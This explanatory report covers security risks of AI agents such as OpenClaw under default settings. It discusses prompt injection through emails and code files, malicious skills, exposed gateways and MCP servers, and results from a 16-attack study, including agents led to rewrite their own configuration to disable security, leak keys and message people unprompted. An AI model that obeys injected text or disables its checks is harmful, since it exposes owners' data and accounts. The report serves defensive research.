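# Security and safety risks of AI agents used with their default settings

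## AI agents and the settings they ship with

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal that a person or organisation has set. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending mail, running a command on a computer or making a payment. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers a question, an agent may open files, write to a colleague and change a record before it answers, usually with the access rights of whoever installed it.

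Every agent comes with a default configuration, the settings it has when it is installed or first switched on. These settings determine who can give the agent work, what it can access and when it must stop and ask for permission. Two people running the same software with the same model can face very different risks because a few values in their configuration files differ.

### One invoice, step by step

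A four-person surveying office, for example, might connect an agent to its shared mailbox, job spreadsheet and accounting program. When a supplier emails an invoice, the office would want the agent to book it against the right job and tell the supplier when to expect payment.

The model chooses what to do, while separate software called the agent runtime gathers the model's input, carries out its tool calls and enforces any limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how the two work together. The runtime waits for an event, which may be a message, a signal from another program or a scheduled alarm, so an agent can start work with nobody at a keyboard. A component called the gateway checks whether the event comes from an approved source. In the surveying office, the event is a notice of new mail from the office's own account, so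 the gateway accepts it regardless of who wrote the email.

Next the runtime assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. It contains notes on the agent's role and the owner's preferences, memories from earlier sessions, the recent conversation, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. A skill is an add-on package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task. The model replies with a short structured text that names a tool and the values to use with it, such as a search of the job spreadsheet for the supplier's name. The runtime runs the search, because the model cannot, and adds the result to the end of the text. The model reads everything again, now with the job number in it, and picks the accounting program. After that result comes back, the model drafts the reply to the supplier. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished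 or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps. The office gets a closing message but may never see the steps in between.

Pirch and colleagues write the loop as a short algorithm. A message list M starts as [p_s, p_u], where p_s is the system prompt built by the runtime and p_u is the event. On each pass, the model computes x = LLM(M) and the runtime appends x to M. If x is a tool call, the runtime executes it and appends the result too. This one list holds the owner's standing instructions, the supplier's email and the output of every tool, so a rule such as "never pay a new supplier without asking" is just more text for the model to weigh against the rest. Text in an email can therefore change what the agent does, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

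### OpenClaw

Much of the public evidence about agents used by ordinary people concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published on November 24, 2025. It runs on the owner's computer, connects to an outside model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram and Signal. It was first called Warelay and had several other names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, before Steinberger settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. In February he announced that he was moving to OpenAI and planned for a non-profit foundation to look after the project. Version 2.0 came out on August 30.

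OpenClaw uses the loop described above. By default, each attempt by a model may run for up to 48 hours, according to *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation.

It is hard to say how many people use OpenClaw. By May 2026 the project had about 366,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, up from 247,000 at the start of March. But stars are bookmarks that take one click to add, so they don't measure use. When OpenClaw introduced its foundation, about half a year after the launch, it reported 4.5 million new "claws" a week without explaining what it had counted. That figure doesn't measure the number of users either, because one person can create several claws and abandon them the same day.

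Figures by type of user are even scarcer. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described agents in March as popular with developers and IT workers. Small businesses and freelancers have used OpenClaw to research sales prospects. Also in March, the Chinese government moved to keep OpenClaw off office computers at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks. Pirch and colleagues mention smart-home control and stock trades among the jobs people give such agents. So people use agents in offices, finance and homes, but none of this evidence shows what share of firms or households run one.

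### What the settings decide

OpenClaw is a good example because its documentation is unusually explicit about its defaults. Five settings matter most, and the values below are from the second half of 2026 unless another date is given.

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* calls the default policy for incoming messages pairing. An unknown person who messages the agent gets a code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores that person until the owner approves the code. To let anyone message the agent, the owner has to choose the "open" policy and also add a wildcard to the list of permitted senders. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and it refuses a wider setting unless a working login protects it.

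The approved list strictly limits which strangers in a chat app can start the agent, but a separate setting controls whose words the model reads. By default, the model receives quoted and forwarded text unchanged, including text from people who are not on the list. All direct messages also go into one shared session by default, which is convenient for a single owner with a phone and a laptop. If the surveying office adds a second employee to the list, the two of them share a conversation with the agent unless somebody changes the setting.

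Under the standard security principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task needs. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a weather skill, which should not be able to read private email. OpenClaw's default setting for running commands on the owner's machine is "full", which lets the agent run commands that are not on a list of permitted ones. This setting does not give the agent administrator rights, but the agent can do roughly what the account it runs under can do. On a personal computer, that account can usually open all of its owner's documents.

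OpenClaw also keeps credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to accounts, in its own folder. Its *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in that folder may hold secrets or private data. The folder contains login data for chat accounts, access tokens for connected services, and transcripts that can include passwords pasted into a chat. Any process or user with access to the files can read the transcripts. The developers recommend disk encryption, tight file permissions and, on a shared machine, a separate user account for the agent, all of which the owner has to set up. The software automatically redacts secrets in logs and transcripts, and no setting turns this off.

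The most important of these settings is whether the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its actions from reaching the rest of the machine. OpenClaw has a strict sandbox, whose standard version has no network connection, a system disk that the agent can read but not change, and a user without administrator rights. But OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that the sandbox is off by default and that commands run directly on the host machine "without prompts".

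Approval prompts ask a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes for commands on the host, ranging from "deny", which blocks every command, through "ask", which asks the owner about any command not on a permitted list, to "full", which runs every command without ordinary prompts. The default amounts to "full". In May 2026, OpenClaw still called this setup "YOLO" and described it as the standard behaviour on the host until the owner tightens it. The owner can apply a preset named "cautious" with one command, but has to know about it.

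With these settings, strangers cannot message the surveyors' agent directly, but it reads email from strangers all day and can run any command on the office computer without asking for approval.

### Three sources of weakness

When something goes wrong with an agent, finding where the weakness came from is more useful than blaming the defaults in general, because it shows who could have prevented the problem.

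A *shipped weakness* is an unsafe setting that the maker chose and the user never changed, such as OpenClaw's inactive sandbox. Pirch and colleagues installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine with its recommended default settings and ran 16 attacks, restoring the machine to the same clean state before each run. They used a monitor in the operating system, rather than the agent's own account, to detect whether the forbidden event had happened, such as a write to a protected file. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All 16 succeeded, including attacks that read stored credentials, overwrote the agent's own program files and altered its logs.

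The security guidance that OpenClaw's developers publish covers one operator, or a team whose members trust each other, and rules out use by people who might attack one another through a shared agent. In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was a "peer", someone able to exchange messages with the agent; the other five attacks came through a malicious skill. On the developers' view, many of the 11 peer attacks show an agent doing what a trusted person told it to do. This is a fair point about design intent, and it means that the 16-out-of-16 result does not measure a stranger's chance of getting into a careful owner's machine. The point is less reassuring for offices, where the owner often trusts people with some things but not with the payroll. The developers warn in the same documentation that any permitted sender in a shared Slack workspace can induce the agent to use its tools, and may be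 able to extract files through it.

A *user-made weakness* arises when the maker ships a safe setting and the user turns it off. Opening OpenClaw's message policy to everyone is a clear case, because the owner has to do it deliberately. The shared session is harder to classify, because it is sensible for one person but leaks information between users when a second person joins. The surveyors added a colleague without changing the setting, so this weakness belongs with the shipped ones. OpenClaw's developers would probably disagree, since the program's security audit recommends separate sessions when it detects several people writing in.

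An *inherent weakness* remains whatever the settings are. The central one follows from the single message list, because current language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, as Pirch and colleagues note. Another is the agent's ability to act. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems both more interesting and more dangerous. An owner can remove that danger only by removing the abilities they installed the agent for. Programming errors can't be fixed by changing settings either, but the maker can repair them with an update. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw between its release and May 2026, five of them critical.

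Settings still matter for risks that no setting can remove. A sandbox doesn't make the model harder to fool, but it limits the damage a fooled model can do. One incident can also have several sources. For example, an agent might obey instructions hidden in an invoice (inherent), then run a harmful command because its sandbox was off by default (shipped), on a machine where the owner had earlier loosened file permissions to get something working (user-made). Fixing any one of the three might have prevented the harm.

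### Why shipped settings tend to stay

Weaknesses in default settings matter mostly because people don't review their settings. The best evidence for this comes from outside computing. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Of those who joined under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, who had to sign up. The options were the same for both groups. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein ran a randomised online experiment in which 161 people made a hypothetical choice about organ donation. 82% ended up as donors when the default was to donate, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate.

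There are reasons to expect defaults to influence users of AI agents at least as strongly as they influence decisions about pensions and organ donation, although the percentages from those areas can't be applied directly to agents. New employees understand what a pension is, but Pirch and colleagues argue that choosing stricter agent settings takes detailed expert knowledge that nobody can reasonably expect of the average user. Fortune likewise reported that most average users are unlikely to fully understand the problems. Users may also not see the settings when they install an agent. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, explains that the August release cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup, so that people reach a first conversation sooner and finish setting up by talking to the agent. This is good product design, but it also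 means that a newcomer can have a working agent before seeing any security options. Earlier in the year, one of the project's maintainers had warned that people who cannot use a command line should not be running OpenClaw.

Users probably leave permissive defaults in place longer than protective ones. When a default blocks something the user wants, such as a message from a friend, the user notices and looks for the setting to change it. A sandbox that is off doesn't get in the way, so nothing prompts the user to turn it on.

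In 2016, malware called Mirai spread through home routers, internet cameras and video recorders whose owners had not changed the factory passwords. It logged in with about 60 username and password pairs that manufacturers had put on every unit. At its peak, Mirai controlled roughly 600,000 devices, which its operators used to flood targets with traffic. In October of that year, an attack on Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address system, made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites unreachable for many users over several hours. Some governments later passed laws against shared factory passwords.

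Mirai exploited a weakness that devices shipped with. OpenClaw does not repeat that specific mistake, because its gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on and it has no universal factory password. But shipping the same settings to many users still carries a risk. In Mirai's case, one decision by a manufacturer left several hundred thousand homes open to the same attack, and an attacker had to work out how to get in only once.

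### How far evidence about OpenClaw reaches

OpenClaw dominates the evidence partly because it is popular and partly because anyone can read its code and documentation. Makers of closed agents publish less, so there is less to cite about their agents, but that doesn't mean those agents are safer. It would also be a mistake to treat OpenClaw as typical. Pirch and colleagues chose its family of agents because, to their knowledge, that family has the broadest and least centrally governed attack surface of any publicly available. They left out coding agents, whose makers control the working environment and tools more tightly, and they draw the same contrast with hosted products.

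Even within the family the design makes a large difference. The same study put three relatives through the same attacks:

| Agent | Design | Successful attacks, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | broad features, no sandbox by default | 16 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a locked container | 11 |
| IronClaw | security-focused rewrite | 7 (4 not applicable) |
| Nanobot | deliberately small program | 7 (1 not applicable) |

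Nanobot's score makes its default configuration look safer than it is. Nanobot ships with its sandbox off, but the researchers turned it on because the project's documentation recommends it, and all five attacks on the host system then failed. Two attacks worked on all four agents: reading another user's data, and sending messages to people the agent had no reason to contact. Those two failures look like problems with the agents' overall design. Most of OpenClaw's other failures seem to result from choices its developers could reverse.

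The choice of model seems to matter less. The main tests used an open-weight model, Qwen 3.5. When the researchers repeated them on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most of the attacks still worked, some after rewording. Newer models may resist better, but the researchers deliberately targeted the software around the model, where a more careful model helps only partly.

These findings may also be out of date. Before version 2.0, the project had put out 106 releases in 230 days, and Rudolph estimates that the August release alone contained about half of all the code changes ever merged into the project. A bug documented in the spring may well be gone. TechSpot lists several protections added in 2.0, including masked requests for credentials, file access restricted to a workspace, and one-time approvals that lapse when an automation changes its behaviour. It also reports that the sandbox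 is still off by default.

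## Agents reachable over the internet without a password

OpenClaw's gateway accepts only local connections by default, but in early 2026 security companies found tens of thousands of OpenClaw gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. Most of them still required a password or token. Some other agent products, and many of the servers that supply agents with tools, required no login.

### How an agent becomes reachable

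A program that accepts network connections listens on an address. If the address is 127.0.0.1, known as loopback, only programs on the same computer can connect. If it is 0.0.0.0, the program accepts connections through every network the computer belongs to. In an office, that usually means colleagues on the same wifi can connect, because the router blocks connections from outside. A server rented from a cloud provider often has a public address, so the same setting can let anyone on the internet connect to the agent.

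OpenClaw's gateway listens only on loopback by default, except in containers, which are packaged environments that isolate a program from the rest of the machine. In a container, it listens on every interface so that outside traffic can reach it. Any setting wider than loopback requires a login, and OpenClaw's setup program generates an access token for this by default.

People get around these defaults because they want to reach their assistant from anywhere. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an article by Cruz for the security company Bitsight, describes the usual route. An owner rents a cheap cloud server, sets the gateway to listen on every interface and opens its control page from home. The page shows an error because OpenClaw treats only local connections as secure, and the error message includes the name of a setting that lifts the restriction. OpenClaw still requires a password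 or token after that, but it accepted the single letter "a" when Cruz tried it.

Other owners left the password on but lost its protection when they put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway. A reverse proxy is common web software that passes outside traffic to a service on the same machine. The gateway then received every connection from its own computer, so it could treat a stranger as the owner. The developers corrected this in a code change titled *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, recorded the same flaw in the part of OpenClaw that handles messages from the BlueBubbles chat service.

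*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes this reliance on a trusted network as a recurring pattern in software that runs AI models. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but following its instructions for sharing it among several users opens it to the whole network. Ray, which spreads computing work over many machines, has a control page with no login by design, and its documentation assumes that a firewall protects it. *InferD* argues that exposure is the predictable result of such choices and not simply of carelessness. That seems right for products whose instructions lead users to the open setting. It fits OpenClaw less well, since its installer shows explicit warnings and its documentation recommends safer ways to connect remotely.

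The same assumption shaped the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which programs called MCP servers offer tools or data to agents. Anthropic released it in November 2024. The first version did not require remote servers to have a login. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a way of connecting tools on one machine. A revision in March 2025 added OAuth 2.1, a standard method for giving one service limited access to an account on another, but the protocol still doesn't require servers to check who is calling.

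### What Microsoft found

In May 2026, Microsoft reported that 15% of remote MCP servers were "severely insecure", meaning that callers could reach sensitive internal data and operations without logging in. The figure comes from Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's security product for customers' cloud systems, and Microsoft gave no sample size. Some of the insecure servers exposed ticketing systems, HR systems and private code repositories. The servers used their own stored access rights instead of the caller's, so anyone who could reach a server could do whatever that server could do.

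It also examined three products that people run on Kubernetes or similar systems. Kubernetes manages software across a group of machines called a cluster.

Mage AI, a platform for building data and AI pipelines, was the worst case. By default, its official installation package for Kubernetes gave the application a public internet address and no login. The web page let visitors run shell commands through an account that effectively had administrator rights over the whole cluster, so anyone on the internet could take control of it. Microsoft found such installations in use and saw attackers exploiting them.

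kagent runs agents that help to administer a cluster. It also came without a login, but the default installation is not reachable from the internet. If an operator exposes it, anyone can ask its agents to deploy malicious software with high privileges or to reveal the keys for connected AI services. AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's own tool for building workflows with several agents, has the same combination of no login and no public address by default. On a copy that somebody had exposed, Microsoft could read the keys in plain text.

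Mage AI was dangerous as shipped, whereas kagent and AutoGen Studio become dangerous only after an operator makes them public. Microsoft groups all three under "exploitable misconfigurations", which it defines as users' configuration choices. That description doesn't fit Mage AI, whose users had made no such choice. It also understates the role of the missing login in kagent and AutoGen Studio, because requiring one would have protected operators who exposed them by accident or to let a colleague in.

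### How many MCP servers are open

Other researchers have measured the share of MCP servers without a login, with results ranging from about 10% to 100% depending on what they counted.

Goldberg's 2025 scan, reported in *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet. Goldberg checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools to an anonymous visitor. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues sent the protocol's opening message to 28,715 candidate addresses and confirmed 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (about 41%) exposed their tools with no authentication. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) had no authentication and exposed their tools on July 21. Padilla also reports that 92% of the servers tested lacked OAuth, but some of those use an ordinary key or token, so fewer than 92% were open.

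An open server is not always a problem, since a service such as a weather forecast has little reason to require a password. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which any visitor could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

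*The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, from the cloud security company Wiz, separates these levels most clearly. About 70% of the exposed servers it studied listed their tools to anyone, about 42% returned real data when called, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system. One server gave out a named person's retirement balance. The 10% figure is fairly close to Microsoft's 15%, which also counts only servers connected to something sensitive. Both companies study business cloud systems, so neither figure covers hobbyists' servers, but both are better guides to likely harm than the larger percentages.

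Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 reachable MCP services on April 28, 2026. Roughly 90 of them advertised a tool for running commands on the machine. Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, did not call any of these tools, so it can't say how many would have run a stranger's commands.

Some servers may be open because they use a version of the protocol that predates its login method, but Wiz and Censys disagree about how common this is. Wiz reports that nearly all the open servers it found still used the original version, while Censys found 89% of services on the March 2025 version, which supports login. The client and server agree on a version when they connect, so the results may differ only because the two scanners requested different versions. If Censys is right, updating the software won't fix much, because most operators already have a version with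 a login method and have not used it.

### Counting exposed OpenClaw instances

On January 25, 2026, a security researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the public internet. According to MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack methods, the researcher accessed the credentials for connected applications and gained full administrator rights inside the agent's container. Within days, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Cruz at Bitsight, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported much larger counts.

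| Scanner | Date in 2026 | Method | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | January 31 | search of scan data for the title of the control page | 21,639 |
| Bitsight (Cruz) | January 27 to February 8 | daily scans of OpenClaw's usual port, added together | more than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | early February | first 24 hours of a live scan of the internet | more than 40,000 |

The totals differ partly because the companies counted instances differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 instances on only 28,663 unique addresses. Bitsight counted every distinct instance it saw over 13 days, including any that had disappeared by the end, but would have missed any whose owners had moved the gateway to a different port. Censys searched on a single day for page titles with the older names Clawdbot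 and Moltbot, so it would have missed installations that already used the name OpenClaw.

Decoys inflate the totals too. Researchers who study attackers set up machines that imitate open agents, and scanners count good imitations as real ones. Hammouchi and Lenzini's system, for example, includes a fake OpenClaw gateway. Censys found an MCP server whose name suggested a large company's live system and whose configuration listed numerous keys, but concluded that it was most likely a decoy or a test.

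An exposed instance may still have a password. Censys noted that most of the OpenClaw pages it could reach required a token before a visitor could do anything. None of the three companies published a count of instances with no login, so the number that a stranger could have taken over is unknown, but it was probably far below the published totals of exposed instances.

A password does not protect an agent if a flaw in the software lets an attacker bypass it, and estimates of how many instances are vulnerable also differ. SecurityScorecard's own page classes 35.4% of the instances as vulnerable to remote code execution, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% were vulnerable. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists 12,812 instances open to remote code execution separately from the 63%, which suggests that the 63% covers more kinds of flaw. These shares also fall as owners install patches.

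According to Censys and OpenClaw's documentation, OpenClaw does not listen on all network interfaces by default on ordinary machines. SiliconANGLE reports, in its account of the same research, that it does so "out of the box", which may be true of some installations in containers. If it were true in general, most of these exposures would be the maker's fault, but on the evidence from Cruz, many owners opened the gateway themselves, often without understanding what they had done.

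The later counts are even further apart. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, repeats a figure of more than 500,000 internet-facing instances for late March. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys counted 63,070 on March 31, all of which had answered a probe that day. The method behind the smaller count is clearer.

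### How quickly attackers arrive

To test whether attackers notice an exposed server, researchers use honeypots, decoy systems that have no real users and record whoever makes contact. Cruz quotes a team that set one up on OpenClaw's usual port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried to manipulate the model with injected instructions. The more skilled ones attacked the gateway directly, trying to get past its login and run commands, so a model better at refusing harmful requests would not have stopped them.

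Hammouchi and Lenzini ran their decoy, which imitated OpenClaw and a range of other AI services, for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes came within hours, although nobody had advertised the server. It recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Of these addresses, 71% sent only one request, and a substantial share belonged to recognised scanning services. But three addresses sent 601 requests carrying a program built to collect cloud passwords and keys. A second version, which supported more cloud systems, appeared three days after the first, so somebody was actively developing the program. The study covered only one server, and Hammouchi and Lenzini make no claim about how common such attacks are elsewhere.

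PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running several agents together, shows how fast attackers can react to a newly announced weakness. An older server component in it shipped with authentication switched off in the code, so anyone who could reach the component could list the owner's agents and start the owner's workflow. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026), from the cloud security company Sysdig, reports that GitHub published a notice of the flaw on May 11, 2026, at 13:56 UTC. At 17:40 the same day, a scanner requested the exact page described in the notice on systems that Sysdig runs to detect such activity, so an owner who checked for updates once a day could easily have been too late.

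Clark calls this rapid exploitation, which slightly overstates the evidence, because the scanner requested the list of agents and moved on without starting a workflow. Clark interprets this as a check that the weakness worked, with any real attack to follow later from other tools. The caller also could not choose what the agents did, because the server ignored the content of the message and ran whatever job the owner had configured. The developers said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that the missing login affected every copy of the old server, but the damage depended on what the owner's workflow could do. That damage might be a large bill for model use, changed files, or messages sent to colleagues.

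Being obscure gave PraisonAI's users little protection. The project had about 7,100 stars on GitHub at the time, roughly a fiftieth of OpenClaw's total that month. Its users also might not have noticed an intruder, because a server that never checks logins records no failed logins. Clark and Wiz both warn that a stranger's request to such a system looks the same as a legitimate one.

### The Moltbook database

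An owner can secure an agent and still lose control of it through a service it uses. Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network where AI agents post and talk to each other, opened in late January 2026 and drew many OpenClaw agents. Within days, a configuration error by its operators had left the whole database open. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), the database held records for more than 32,000 registered agents, including keys, verification codes and private messages.

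No setting on an owner's computer could have prevented this. Even an agent that listened only on loopback, with a strong token and a strict list of senders, had its Moltbook key in that database. Owners could limit the damage only by giving the agent little to reveal in its messages or by keeping it off the site. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, told Fortune that the episode deserved attention as a warning of what could happen once agents run company systems or financial transactions. The comparison is fair in one respect, since a business that connects its agent to an outside booking or payment service also relies on a database whose settings it can't see.

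### After a maker changes the default

Mage AI turned authentication on by default after Microsoft reported the problem. This protects new installations. Microsoft does not say what happened to existing ones, but evidence from other products suggests that some probably stayed open.

PraisonAI fixed its flaw in version 4.6.34. But Clark warns that any copy started from the project's sample deployment file uses that file's settings, which turn the login off and make the server listen on every network interface. The file contains no warning for the operator. Clark therefore advises owners to check existing installations as well as upgrade.

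OpenClaw had a similar problem. Earlier versions let owners run the gateway without authentication, and the developers removed that option when the project took its present name at the end of January. The number of exposed instances under the previous name, Moltbot, kept growing over the following days, although Cruz had expected the older versions to fall out of use. Cruz found no explanation for the growth, but old installation guides and saved copies of the software may have contributed.

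Some exposure disappears without any help from the maker. CyberDesserts reports that the number of exposed OpenClaw instances fell sharply from its February peak by the end of March, and credits public warnings and changes by operators. Many MCP servers are also short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 were unreachable three days later. These included nine with the most serious rating, which their operators had either fixed or shut down.

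## What an installed agent and its add-ons can do

An agent inherits the rights of the account it runs under. If the surveying office installs its agent under the office manager's account, the agent can open the payroll folder and the manager's private documents, although it needs neither to book an invoice. Similarly, a token that lets the agent book invoices in an online accounting program may also let it approve payments if the program offers no narrower permission.

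Desktop programs have always inherited their user's access rights, so a word processor could, in principle, read the payroll folder. But its developers fixed in code what it does, whereas an agent chooses its next action from everything the user's account allows, and text it has just read can influence that choice.

Phones restrict programs more tightly. Android keeps each app out of other apps' files, and the developer selects from a set of permissions that the user then grants. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, argues that this is hard to copy for agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. The surveyors might ask their agent to book an invoice in the morning and plan a site visit in the afternoon, and it should have different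 permissions for each task.

### The confused deputy

A program with broad permissions is dangerous when people with fewer permissions can tell it what to do. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to detect that it should not use that permission on the customer's behalf.

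Security researchers now use "confused deputy" for any trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its permissions. An AI agent fits the description well because it has its owner's permissions and reads requests that other people can write.

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). Instagram users who had lost access to their accounts could ask it for a password reset link. From about April 17, attackers requested reset links for other people's accounts and gave their own email addresses, and the system sent the links. Meta told Maine's attorney general that 20,225 people were affected (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). The accounts reportedly taken include those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior member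 of the US Space Force, according to SecurityWeek.

The true number may be lower. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the state's count of 37 an upper bound because some of the people who reset a password through the tool may have been the accounts' real owners. Meta discovered the attacks on May 31, about six weeks after they began, and disabled the assistant that day.

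Press reports mostly described hackers tricking a chatbot. Meta says instead that the AI tool "worked properly" and that a bug in separate code kept the system from comparing the requested email address with the one on file. If this is accurate, the case is a clearer example of a confused deputy. The support system could start a reset for any account, which the person asking could not do, and the only check that would have distinguished the account's owner from a stranger was missing. A model more resistant to manipulation would probably not have helped much, because the attackers seem to have needed no clever wording. Meta says it will repair the check before it relaunches the tool.

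The victims had not installed the assistant and could not change its settings. But according to Meta, accounts with two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, stayed safe even when an attacker had reset the password. This protection was optional, and many users had never turned it on. Tangermann had earlier reported that the attackers could also get past two-factor authentication. Meta's letter came later and is more specific, so it is probably right, although Meta has an interest in reporting fewer victims.

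### Agents compared with operating systems

For decades, operating systems have had to run programs that nobody fully trusts. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents should use the same methods, and they match the parts of an agent to the parts of an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user. The runtime corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which decides whether to allow each request. Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed set of requests a program can make to the kernel. Skills correspond to installed programs, and the text the model reads corresponds to memory.

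Treating the model as an untrusted user means putting the protection outside the model. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system's kernel checks whether the account has permission, regardless of the request's purpose. Many agents instead have security rules in their instructions, which the model may not follow. Under the operating-system approach, the model could only propose an action, and the runtime would check it against a policy the model cannot change. Security engineers call this check complete mediation when it applies to every request.

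None of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined separates data the way an operating system does. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, so a web browser can't read a password manager's memory. If the surveyors' agent looks up a salary and then opens a supplier's email, both texts sit in the same message list, and the email can influence what the agent does with the salary. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, labelling text by where it came from, and keeping a separate workspace for each user.

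*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reaches similar conclusions from eleven real attacks on products including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. In all eleven, information could flow where it should not. The paper also classes six as failures of least privilege. In one, text hidden in a code file caused Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to leak secret keys from a developer's machine. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted one, and a single gap of this kind can make a policy fail completely.

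The comparison between an agent's runtime and a kernel is harder to apply when somebody has to write the policy. A kernel enforces precise rules, such as which accounts may read which files. An agent's owner gives an instruction like "deal with the supplier invoices", which someone or something has to turn into a list of permitted actions and revise as the work goes on. The runtime could block a payment to an unknown bank account, but it could not easily check whether the agent had booked an invoice to the job the owner meant.

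Researchers disagree somewhat about how close a solution is. Pirch and colleagues think that just combining protections already found in different agents would bring real improvement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts more weight on unsolved research problems, especially how to write reliable policies and how to track information once a model has mixed it with other text. Both can be right, because known methods can already block an agent's access to most of a computer, but controlling what it does with data it legitimately needs is much harder.

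### Which defences failed in the four-agent study

Pirch and colleagues tested this argument by running 16 attacks on OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The attacker knew each agent's source code and default settings and could send messages or plant a skill, but had no direct access to the computer. The researchers left out attacks on the web control page and assumed the procedure for approving new contacts worked.

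The results look quite different when sorted by the defence each attack was meant to test. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each agent.

| Defence | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
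| Sandbox protecting the host and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

Sandboxes made the biggest difference, although Nanobot's was off until the researchers enabled it. IronClaw's sandbox stopped four attacks, but an attacker could still get the agent to rewrite its own configuration and disable security measures. NemoClaw protected its program files, credentials and configuration but revealed its system prompt. Pirch and colleagues attribute the failures in IronClaw and NemoClaw to minor mistakes.

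NemoClaw's sandbox is a container that protects the computer, but the users and skills inside it still share everything, and all five attacks on the separation between them worked. In an office using NemoClaw, for example, one employee could read what another had told the agent.

IronClaw did well partly because it has fewer features, which made four of the attacks impossible. Its list of permitted web addresses covers some of its tools, but the agent still fetched a page from an address the researchers had chosen. Only NemoClaw, which filters traffic at the network level, blocked that request.

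The attacks that worked on all four agents needed little skill. The attacker read another user's data by asking the agent for a secret that user had given it. The agents also sent unsolicited messages, although their designers built them mainly to reply to people. In a business, the data leak could expose salaries or client details to a colleague. The messaging flaw could let an outsider with access to the agent write to customers in the firm's name.

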